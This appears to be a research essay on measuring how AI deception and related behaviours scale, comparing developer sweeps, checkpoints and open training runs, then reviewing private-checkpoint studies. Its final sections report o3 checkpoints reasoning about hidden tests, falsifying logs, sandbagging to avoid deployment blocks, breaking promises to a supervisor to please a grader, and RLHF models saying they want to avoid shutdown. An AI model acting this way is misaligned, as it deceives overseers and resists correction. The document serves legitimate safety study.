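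A single company's sweep is weak evidence about AI in general. It estimates the average slope across all developers with a standard error of √(9 + 1.4) = 3.2, only slightly better than the estimate from thirty public models when their families are ignored. Nearly all of that error comes from having only one developer, so adding more of that developer's models would barely reduce it.

| What developers share | Total models | Standard error of the average slope |
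|---|---|---|
| One developer, six sizes | 6 | 3.2 |
| One developer, twelve sizes | 12 | 3.1 |
| Three developers, two sizes each | 6 | 1.9 |
| Three developers, six sizes each | 18 | 1.9 |
| Six developers, two sizes each | 12 | 1.4 |

Each set of models covers a thousandfold range of compute. Researchers would learn more about the average trend from three developers who each shared one small and one large model than from one developer who shared a dozen models. But two points always lie on a straight line, so pairs can't show whether a trend bends. Three or four sizes from each developer would be a sensible compromise.

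Researchers given access learn mostly about the developer that grants it, so for wider conclusions, the number of developers taking part matters more than how much each one shares. Even with full sweeps from three developers, a prediction of the slope for a fourth that had shared nothing would have an error of 3.5. The calculation also treats the participating companies as a random sample. If companies with worrying trends are less willing to share, the average will look better than it really is, and the standard error won't reflect this bias.

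A sweep is clearly valuable to an assessor embedded in one company, because that company's models are the ones under review. A research programme on how deception changes with scale would gain more if several companies agreed to run the same tests on modest sweeps.

### How much the assumptions matter

These conclusions depend mainly on τ. If every family had the same slope, outsiders could learn it from open families and would have little need for a closed developer's sweep.

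| Differences in slope between families (τ) | Error when predicting a closed developer's slope from eight open families | Error from that developer's own sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 1.2 |

The two methods are equally precise when τ is about 0.7 points per decade. Below that value, the open families are the better source, even for a company that has shared nothing.

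Real families appear to differ by more than this. Romanou and colleagues fitted a slope for each of six open families, using questions whose answers don't depend on where a person lives. Accuracy rose with size in all six, but the slope for Google's Gemma family was about seven times the slope for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models. The standard deviation of the six slopes was roughly half their average. If the same ratio held for a behaviour with an average slope of 4, τ would be about 2, and predicting a closed developer's slope from open families would give an error of 2.3, still about twice the error of a sweep. However, four of the six families had only two sizes, so some of the apparent variation may be noise in single models. Romanou and colleagues left out frontier models because their developers do not publish parameter counts.

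Research on evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, allows a more direct comparison of pooled and within-family trends. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It looked in each model's internal activations for a direction that separated test prompts from deployment prompts. The separation grew with size, and the study fitted a single power law to all the models. It concluded that size mattered more than family. But it had excluded Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, on the grounds that test questions might have leaked into their training data.

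Manek (2026) revisited the question in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, testing more sizes per family and including Qwen again. The score was the probability that the probe would correctly order a random pair of prompts, one from a test and one from deployment, so 50% is chance. In three Gemma 2 models the score fell from 76% at 2 billion parameters to 59% at 27 billion, a slope of about −15 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. In six Qwen 2.5 models it rose, fell and partly recovered, and a straight line through the scores has a slope of −0.8 with a standard error of 3.2. Manek found little sign that the models had memorised the test, although the checks could not rule out subtler forms of contamination.

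A gap of 14 points between two families' slopes makes a τ of 3 look conservative. But the gap comes from one measurement on a handful of small models, and it reflects a signal in the activations rather than behaviour. Manek also tested different models from the 2025 study, which had five sizes of the later Gemma 3, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Together they show how much a pooled trend can depend on which families the researcher includes.

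The Qwen results are also the closest thing here to a real size sweep, and their scores lie about 4.7 points from the fitted line, compared with the σ of 3 assumed in the illustrative sweep. With that much noise, the developer's six-model sweep would have a standard error of 1.9, and its power to detect a slope of 4 would fall below 60% even if σ were known. Part of the scatter may reflect a real bend in the trend, but a straight-line analysis would still count it as noise.

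Other evidence is more favorable to the public pool. Cai and colleagues removed large models such as Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B from their data and tried to predict their benchmark scores. They used a slope shared by all families and set each family's offsets from its smaller models. Nearly all the true scores fell within the 95% prediction intervals, although the intervals were wide on two benchmarks where scores did not rise cleanly with size. This is good evidence that a shared slope can work for well-established measures of skill. Cai and colleagues suggest letting slopes differ between families in future work, but they also report that an earlier method, which fitted a separate slope for every family and benchmark, predicted poorly. That fits the calculation above, in which a slope estimated from four sizes alone has an error of 2.7.

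The assumed scatter in offsets may also make the pool look less precise than it is. With a slope of 4 and a scatter of 10 points, size would explain only about 5% of the variation among thirty public models. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception on prompts that gave models no reason to deceive. Size explained about a third of the variation among the open models, and larger models deceived less. Thirty models would usually be enough to detect a trend that strong, but the trend would still mix the effect of size with that of changing recipes.

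### Why a hundred checkpoints are still one run

Developers save many more checkpoints than finished models, but these don't amount to a large supply of extra data points. A researcher can still use them to see quite precisely how a behaviour changed during a particular run, because every checkpoint in a run shares the run's offset, which cancels from the slope within that run just as a family's offset does.

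Claims that go beyond the tested run are less certain, because two runs of one recipe can follow somewhat different paths depending on their random starting weights and the order of their data. This is why van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained small models with new seeds. Suppose the slopes of repeated runs differ by 1 point per decade. Every checkpoint in a run shares that run's departure from the typical slope, so testing more of them cannot average it away.

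A hundred checkpoints saved at equal intervals, one after every 1% of training, span two decades of compute. They are unevenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, with half of them in the last doubling. Sxx is 16, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 3/√16, or 0.75. Including the difference between runs raises it to 1.25. A thousand checkpoints from the same run would still leave a standard error of slightly more than 1. Three runs with 33 checkpoints each would bring it to about 1.0 with almost the same amount of testing. These figures are for one developer's recipe, so τ still applies to any claim about other developers.

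Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating repeated measurements of the same subject as independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example with two rats, each measured ten times. Treating the results as twenty independent measurements gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2 for the average of the population the rats came from. The correct analysis, with a sample size of two, gives −46 to 119. Measuring the same rats more times would hardly narrow the correct interval. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), on drawing many answers from one model, states that observations with a correlation of ρ can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, a hundred observations would be worth about two.

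A second difficulty is that a checkpoint need not behave like a smaller model trained with the same compute. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes the same compute as training one with 1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, but the first is a large model early in its training and the second is a small model trained very thoroughly. Developers also usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) towards the end of a run, which improves the final model, and most checkpoints come from before that happens.

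*EvoLM* (2025) measured this problem by training models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens from start to finish and comparing them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning, and *EvoLM* warns against using them in place of fully trained smaller models. If every intermediate checkpoint fell short by the same amount, the slope among them would be unaffected, but scores would jump at the final model for reasons unrelated to scale. A researcher who included the final model would overestimate how fast the skill was growing.

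Checkpoints can still help in fitting trends. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), which compared many families of models, found that adding intermediate checkpoints greatly improved the fit of scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and data. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found the benefit unreliable and dependent on other choices in the analysis. The two results are compatible because a checkpoint carries information about how a particular model learns. The safest approach is to give each run its own offset and slope and to count each run, not each checkpoint, as one piece of evidence. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) likewise allows for correlated errors among checkpoints of one run when calculating how precisely a scaling law can be known.

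To measure the effect of scale, then, researchers should ask for separately trained models first and use checkpoints as a supplement.

### Forecasting past the largest model

The most important use of a trend is to predict a model that doesn't exist yet. Errors grow with distance, because a small mistake in the slope is multiplied by every further decade. For a new model at log compute x*, the variance of the difference between its forecast and measured rates is

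σ² × [1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx]

The first term is noise in the new model's own score, the second is error in the height of the line, and the third is error in the slope. For a model one decade (a factor of ten) beyond the largest in the six-model sweep, x* is 2.5 decades from the average. The bracket then comes to 2.16, and the typical forecast error is 4.4 points. For a model two decades beyond the largest, the typical error is 5.3 points.

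This error is large compared with an expected change of 4 points. With σ estimated from the same six models, the 95% interval one decade out is about ±12 points. A sweep of this size could help predict a steep rise, but a forecast of a modest change would be little better than a guess.

The sweep's advantage over public data is also smaller here than one would expect from the slopes. An outsider can test the developer's current flagship and add the average slope from the eight open families. If the next model used the same recipe, that forecast would have an error of 5.4 points one decade out, compared with 4.4 from the developer's sweep. Over such a short distance, noise in the two scores accounts for much of the error in both methods. At two decades the outsider's error grows to 7.9, against 5.3 from the sweep, so the sweep is more useful when the next model is a larger step up in scale.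 It is also more useful if the researcher wants to know what would happen without the flagship's safety training, which an outsider can't learn by testing the flagship.

All these figures assume that the recipe stays the same, but developers often change their recipes. With a scatter of 10 points, two unrelated recipes would typically differ by about 14 points, which is as much as the effect of three and a half tenfold increases in compute at a slope of 4 points per tenfold increase. Successive recipes from one company presumably differ less, but the direction of the change is hard to predict. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* found less deceptive behaviour in Alibaba's Qwen3 models than in the earlier Qwen2.5, but more in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. A developer could measure such a shift by training one or two small models with both the old recipe and the new one, though the shift might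 be a different size in a large model.

The formulas also assume a straight line, which Manek's Qwen models did not follow. A researcher who had only the three smallest models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, would have found scores rising steeply, by 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters. That line predicts a score of 84% for the next model, which has 7 billion parameters. The measured score was 69%, the lowest of the six models.

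## What openly released training runs show

The Qwen scores show that a trend in small models can fail at the next size up, but one model family isn't enough to tell how often that happens. A few organisations publish models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, along with their intermediate checkpoints. Researchers have used these releases to measure how much small models, checkpoints and repeated runs improve a forecast, and how accurate forecasts from the public pool are without them.

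### Pythia and its successors

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the first widely used suite of this kind. *Pythia* (2023) introduced models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, designed for studying how language models change with training and scale. The suite later grew to ten sizes, starting at 14 million parameters. EleutherAI trained every model on the same 300 billion tokens of English text and saved each one 154 times: before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps.

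These models are very weak by the standards of 2026. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a summary of the technical report on Pythia's newest successor, notes that the largest of them does no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and solves fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. EleutherAI also did not train them further after pretraining. Researchers have mostly used Pythia to study memorisation, learning dynamics and the inner workings of models, and it is of little use for studying deception.

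The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), another non-profit, are much closer to what outsiders want from frontier developers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, released with their data, checkpoints and logs. Ai2 also published a 1-billion-parameter version. For all four sizes, it released versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists these sequences from base model to finished assistant, and anyone can download the models without applying. A researcher can therefore follow one behaviour across both model sizes and training stages.

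Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) went further in *Olmo 3* and released every intermediate checkpoint. But OLMo 3 comes in only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is too few to show whether a trend is straight or curved. In March 2026, Ai2 (2026) released OLMo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, again with checkpoints and with versions from before and after fine-tuning and DPO. In a controlled comparison, Ai2 found that it matched OLMo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer training tokens, so the change in architecture helped about as much as doubling the training data.

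Ai2 released Olmicro, Pythia's direct successor, on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2 trained the larger models on proportionally more text, so training compute roughly triples from each size to the next. It also tried fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on these models, but PyTorchKR reports that the release includes neither the resulting models nor the code for that stage.

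| Release | Sizes (parameters) | Pretraining checkpoints | Post-training stages released | Training compute of the largest model | GPT-5's compute as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2023 | Ten, from 14 million to 12 billion | 154 per size | None | 2 × 10²² | 3,300 |
| OLMo 2, 2024–2025 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Yes | Fine-tuning, DPO, finished model | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 55 |
| OLMo 3, 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Yes, all of them | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 60 |
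| Olmicro, 2026 | Five, from 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 in total | None | 8 × 10²² | 800 |

The compute figures are approximate, and the last column relies on Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. More recent frontier models may be further from the models in the table. K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model, with a multiple of about 15, is closer to the frontier than any model in the table.

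One advantage of open releases over access under a closed developer's controls is that outsiders can check the training recipe by repeating it. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, retrained the smaller OLMo 3 model from scratch on Google's chips and matched the original on held-out measures.

Ai2 also published Olmicro's optimiser states, the extra information needed to resume training from a checkpoint. Researchers can use them to work around the shortfall that *EvoLM* measured in checkpoints from the middle of a run. They can resume from the checkpoint, lower the learning rate to zero over a short stretch of training, and compare the results as finished models. A frontier developer could do the same internally before giving outsiders access.

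In the Olmicro sweep, the four smaller models together took about 40% as much computing time as the largest, according to estimates that PyTorchKR reproduces. If each model used ten times the compute of the next smaller one, instead of three times, all the smaller models together would add only about 11% to the compute used for the largest.

### How well small models predict larger ones

Ai2 tested whether Olmicro's scores rise predictably with model size by fitting a trend line to the four smaller models and using it to predict the score of the largest. Each score is an average over tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and coding, and scores rose from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest. Ai2 reports that the prediction was within 0.3 points.

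This is more accurate than the earlier assumptions about deception would suggest. If each model's score had 3 points of noise, a forecast one step beyond four evenly spaced models would typically miss by about 4.7 points and come within 0.3 points only about one time in twenty. A single forecast could be lucky, but an average over many capability tests is probably much less noisy than the rate of one behaviour.

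Choshen, Zhang and Andreas tested many more families in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They gathered training records for 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over a thousand scaling laws to predict loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. Their formula adds a fixed minimum loss to one term that shrinks as parameters increase and another that shrinks as training tokens increase. For each family, they set aside the largest model, fitted the formula to the rest and compared the predicted loss with the actual loss.

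The best forecasts typically missed by about 4%, compared with an average error of 18% for a baseline that assumed the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one. An error of 4% is probably close to the lowest achievable, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can differ in loss by up to about 3.5%.

Using checkpoints from throughout training, except the very earliest, gave clearly better forecasts than using only those from the end. For Pythia and for OPT, a family of models from Meta, leaving out checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training cut the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. *(Mis)Fitting* found the benefit of checkpoints unreliable, but reported that including them often made the fitted law less sensitive to other analysis choices.

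Choshen and colleagues found that many small, partly trained models were often more useful for forecasting than a few large ones, because a single unusual model can skew a forecast based on only a few. They call five models "a safe bet". Adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse, as happened with Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter version.

They also asked companies that train large models to publish losses and test results from several checkpoints, even where they can't release the weights. This would be one of the easiest requests for a developer to grant, and it would provide most of the data needed to study loss. Studying deception would also require the developer to test each checkpoint for deception.

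Developers often choose pretraining data by training small models on each candidate dataset, assuming that the best dataset for a small model will also be best for a large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. This produced 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints, although most of the repeat runs stopped after a quarter of their training.

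Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better model at 1 billion parameters. The predictions were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and the smaller models needed only about 2% of the compute of the larger ones. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law across several sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than comparing models of one size.

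This suggests that a full sweep may be unnecessary when the only question is which of two recipes is better. Training one small model with each would give a reasonable, though far from certain, chance of identifying the better one. But Magnusson and colleagues found that the trends for different datasets often crossed, so which recipe is better can depend on model size.

The success rate also depended heavily on the test. Researchers could use small models to rank datasets on an easy science quiz with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the rankings were little better than chance until the smaller models were nearly as large as the target. Nobody has established whether a measure of deception would behave more like the science quiz or BoolQ.

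One of the team's results suggests a way to improve safety tests. On two coding benchmarks, the small models succeeded so rarely that their success rates could not rank the datasets. When the team measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution, about 80% of the rankings were right. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. Small models that never make a false report in a thousand tasks may likewise give false reports a probability that rises measurably with model size. To check this, outside researchers would need output probabilities, which Bucknall and Trager included in their proposed research interface.

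Checkpoints were as useful for ranking data as finished models that had used the same compute. This is compatible with *EvoLM*, because if every checkpoint fell short by a similar amount, their order would stay the same.

### How much runs of the same recipe differ

Van der Wal and colleagues trained each of the five smallest Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters, nine more times to measure how much chance affects a single run. With the original runs, this gave ten versions of each size.

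Runs of the same size generally had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their individual answers differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. On two science tests, kappa between runs settled at about 0.5, so two models with nearly the same score often made mistakes on different questions. Safety researchers therefore have reason to compare rates of a behavior over many prompts, since a single example of deception may not recur in a second run of the same recipe, let alone at another size.

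Two of the fifty runs had clearly unusual scores. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. In an ordinary sweep, one such run could distort the whole trend. An outsider who tested only the finished models would not know about the spikes, so a request for a sweep should include the loss curves.

In somewhat larger models, with 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy on most tests varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on some datasets. Testing on a random set of a thousand tasks adds an error of at most 1.6 points, and combining the two in quadrature gives about 2.6 points. This is close to the 3 points assumed in the earlier calculation, although measurements of deception could be noisier than multiple-choice accuracy.

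Choshen and colleagues recommend using extra compute to train models of new sizes rather than repeating old sizes with new seeds. New sizes are better for revealing a bend in the trend, but a few repeats still help show whether an apparent bend is larger than the differences between runs of the same size.

Nobody has published comparable repeat training runs for a large model. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. They mention that another group had trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times but had not released the checkpoints as of 2025.

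### What the public pool can do without a sweep

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) makes the strongest case that outsiders can rely on public models alone. It compares 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. The scores tended to rise and fall together. One combined score, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three combined scores together accounted for about 97%.

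They then divided the forecast into two steps:

capability = family efficiency × log(compute) + family offset

score on a new task = an S-shaped function of capability

Only the first step differs between model families. An outsider can skip that step by measuring capability directly with the standard benchmarks, and can then ignore both the training recipe and the amount of compute.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that had used no more training compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included several on which performance had seemed to jump unpredictably with scale. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on training compute. The researchers also published their fitted curves in advance and found four months later that they held for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate analysis,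 results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

The method also requires evaluating only a few models. Twelve models, chosen to cover a wide range of abilities, were enough to reproduce the trends from all 47. Because the public pool contains so many models, it can reveal a smooth curve where a single family with three to five sizes would seem to show a sudden jump.

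This is good evidence that outsiders can forecast capabilities without a developer's help. The method is less helpful for forecasting deception, because its second step assumes that equally capable models will behave alike. Two models with the same benchmark scores can lie at very different rates if one company trained harder against lying. The method also does not show what more compute would do if a company kept its training recipe fixed. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only capabilities and did not account for differences within families or for leaked test questions.

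Choshen and colleagues tested another way to use public data, applying the effect of model size measured in one model family to another. With this method and checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter version to within 1%. The method did badly for OPT. Predicting the 175-billion-parameter model from the 30-billion one gave an error of 15%, hardly better than assuming no improvement, and starting from smaller models gave errors of up to 37%. An outsider with only the smaller models could not have known which family would be predictable.

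*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, late November 2026) estimates how much models improve for reasons other than better pretraining. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and how well its base model predicted text. The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores. With base model quality held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% interval 35% to 75%).

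The analysis required base models, which many developers don't release. Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no public base model. Ivanov also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. Even when a very large model's weights are public, some researchers lack the hardware to run it. Restricting the analysis to one company's models could change the estimate considerably, though 52% stayed within the error bars each time. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

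Openly released training runs are least useful when several parts of the training recipe change together. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of two such changes by training their own small models. They combined model designs published between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years, including pairings that no developer had released. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models.

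### What open checkpoints have shown about behaviour

Researchers have used open training runs much more to study capabilities than to study safety. One of the clearest exceptions is a study by van der Wal and colleagues, who tracked gender bias through training with three tests: whether models matched pronouns to the gender of a noun, preferred stereotyped sentences, and favoured male words over female ones.

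The models began to learn grammatical gender between steps 100 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step run, and shifted abruptly towards male words at about the same time. Bias on the broader stereotype test also rose around then, but less sharply. Because the preference for male words appeared in the first 1% of training, it is unlikely to have come mainly from something late in the run, such as the final portion of the data. The result doesn't show which text was responsible, and van der Wal and colleagues think that much of the variation in their bias scores came from poor tests.

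Researchers can use OLMo 3 to ask a similar question about reinforcement learning. With other open-weight models, researchers had found that training with meaningless rewards could improve test scores as much as training with correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues explain that this can happen when the test questions were already in the pretraining or midtraining data, which most developers keep secret. They therefore removed any training problems that overlapped with the earlier data for the OLMo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears in this setup, researchers can search everything the model saw beforehand. Outsiders face the same uncertainty about where reward-seeking in frontier models comes from.

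Open recipes can also reveal a flaw in ordinary size comparisons. PyTorchKR notes that Google distilled the small Gemma 3 models from a larger one, and that Meta did the same for the small Llama 3.2 models, so comparing sizes in those families has the same weakness as comparing a frontier model with its proposed analog. The 2025 study of evaluation awareness included Gemma 3, so the smooth trend it found may partly result from distillation. Repeating the measurement on Olmicro, whose five sizes share one recipe without distillation, would be a simple way to check this.

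### Limits of open runs as substitutes for frontier models

The experiments that measure the value of small models and repeated runs were done at small scale. Training each of the largest models in *DataDecide* took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-5. Its 80% success rate is for predictions from models with 150 million parameters to models with 1 billion, a 50-fold gap in compute. The experiments give no figure for predictions from a small model to one trained with thousands of times more compute.

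Post-training also differs between open and closed developers. Ai2's longest published reinforcement-learning run produced the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Think. Data Phoenix reports that Ai2 extended the original run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining the base model took nearly a million GPU-hours. Ai2's reinforcement learning mainly covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat. Anthropic found openings for cheating in its computer-use environments, and an open run without similar environments can't show how a model responds to those openings.

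Openly released models are becoming capable enough for some kinds of research that earlier ones were too weak for. OLMo 3.1 Think solves 78% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, whereas Pythia's largest model failed almost all school arithmetic problems. Researchers can use OLMo to study whether a model's written reasoning is honest, or whether the model exploits a faulty grader on a coding problem. But the suites with the most sizes, Pythia and Olmicro, contain only base models, and OLMo 3, which has the most extensive reinforcement learning, comes in just two sizes.

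Behaviours that depend on long, independent work are still the hardest to study this way. To misuse a password during a task, a model has to find the password, recognise what it opens and carry out the plan. A small model that fails to find the password will have a misuse rate of zero, and so will one that could misuse it but declines. Measuring output probabilities helps when the bad behaviour is a single sentence, such as a false report, but much less when it takes dozens of steps, because a small model may never reach the point where it could choose to misbehave.

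## Safety studies made with developers' private checkpoints

Frontier developers have models that can complete the long tasks on which open models fail, and a few teams have used unreleased versions to study how unwanted behaviour develops. Anthropic published an early study of this kind, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in December 2022. Perez, Ringer and colleagues had a language model write 154 sets of test questions, many about a model's own views and preferences. They put the questions to Anthropic models that ranged from 810 million to 52 billion parameters and had received different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer.

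When a question came with a short biography of the user, larger models more often gave the answer that person would probably favour. The largest models did so more than 90% of the time on philosophy and language-technology questions. RLHF did not remove this tendency, and it made models more likely to say that they wanted to avoid being shut down. Outsiders could reuse the questions, which Anthropic released, but had no comparable set of models to test.

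Outside researchers could now run much of that experiment themselves on the four sizes of OLMo 2, which come with versions from before and after post-training. But its questions have become less informative. A model that says it would accept being shut down may act differently when working as an agent, and recent models often recognise such questions as tests. Reinforcement learning now also relies heavily on automatic graders, and recent studies have examined how models reason about those graders and whether the models try to please them.

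### Awareness of grading during o3's training

Several of these studies use checkpoints of o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. The model writes out its reasoning in a "chain of thought" before it answers. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research reported behaviour consistent with scheming in several frontier models. During that project, the researchers saw o3 occasionally remark that a task looked like a test of alignment, and they found that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved.

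Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined a part of o3's training in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning only to improve the model's skills. This part came before any safety training and included no alignment environments. Over its course, the share of attempts at alignment tests in which the model reasoned that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of skill, the rate stayed at zero.

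Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario it has been given, such as hidden tests that might run after it submits its code. They used a language model to judge the chains of thought and found that metagaming increased on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks.

They checked several explanations for the increase. In Log Falsification, a test that pressures the model to alter records of readings above a permitted limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a test of deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), awareness of the test rose when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would. The model also became no better at telling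 test transcripts from real ones when asked directly, which suggests that it had only become more inclined to think about tests.

Later checkpoints also used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often to refer to an imagined evaluator. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms. Searching the finished model's reasoning for "reward" or "test" would have missed some of them.

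Comparing the last of these checkpoints with the released o3 shows how misleading a finished model can be:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

An outsider running Log Falsification on the released model would have found almost nothing wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not know whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On the sandbagging test, both metagaming and misbehaviour increased after the checkpoint. The comparison covers all the training between the two versions, so safety training may not have caused every difference.

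Metagaming is not harmful in itself. During the period studied, the rate of misaligned actions rose in some tests and stayed similarly high in others, and the model very rarely succeeded in cheating its training environments. The checkpoints are therefore stronger evidence that the model's reasoning changed than that its conduct became worse.

Researchers could not have located this change using public models. They could have compared o3 with earlier and later releases, but those models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI does not normally show outsiders o3's full chain of thought. The figures come from a single training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming also increased in more recent runs, but give no numbers.

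### Whether the model sides with its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The study measured this by changing those beliefs and observing what the model did. It did not rely on what the model wrote about its grader, because a model may think about its grader and still do what its developer wants, or may try to please the grader without ever mentioning it.

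The team wrote false claims into thousands of invented documents, including style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, and fine-tuned the model on them. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact Python syntax for building lists, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the opposite. If the first copy wrote more comprehensions than the second, the model was following the grader. The documents described only the preferences of the grader and users and never showed an AI model acting on them, so the copies had no example to imitate.

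Giving the two parties opposing preferences solved a problem from the team's early trials, where models tended to assume that the other parties agreed when the documents gave only one party's preference. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted them. A model might similarly write what the grader rewards because it thinks users want the same thing.

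The study's main measure uses log-odds. For a behaviour that occurs in a proportion p of attempts,

log-odds(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

gap = log-odds(rate when the grader favours the behaviour) − log-odds(rate when the grader opposes it)

The other party always holds the opposite preference, so a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. A difference in percentage points would understate the effect on behaviours that were already very common or very rare.

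Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, again from before any safety training. They used three harmless features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They included European law as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. The four parties make six pairs. With three features and two opposite versions of each set of beliefs, the team needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. They then gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task.

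Averaged over those tasks, the gap in favour of the grader generally widened from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. In pairs without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favour rose clearly on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but the rise was smaller and less consistent on two of the other main tests.

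The same method gave a more troubling result when the conflict was about honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its work only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model was given documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

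| Checkpoint | Broken promises, grader believed to reward completion | Broken promises, grader believed to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

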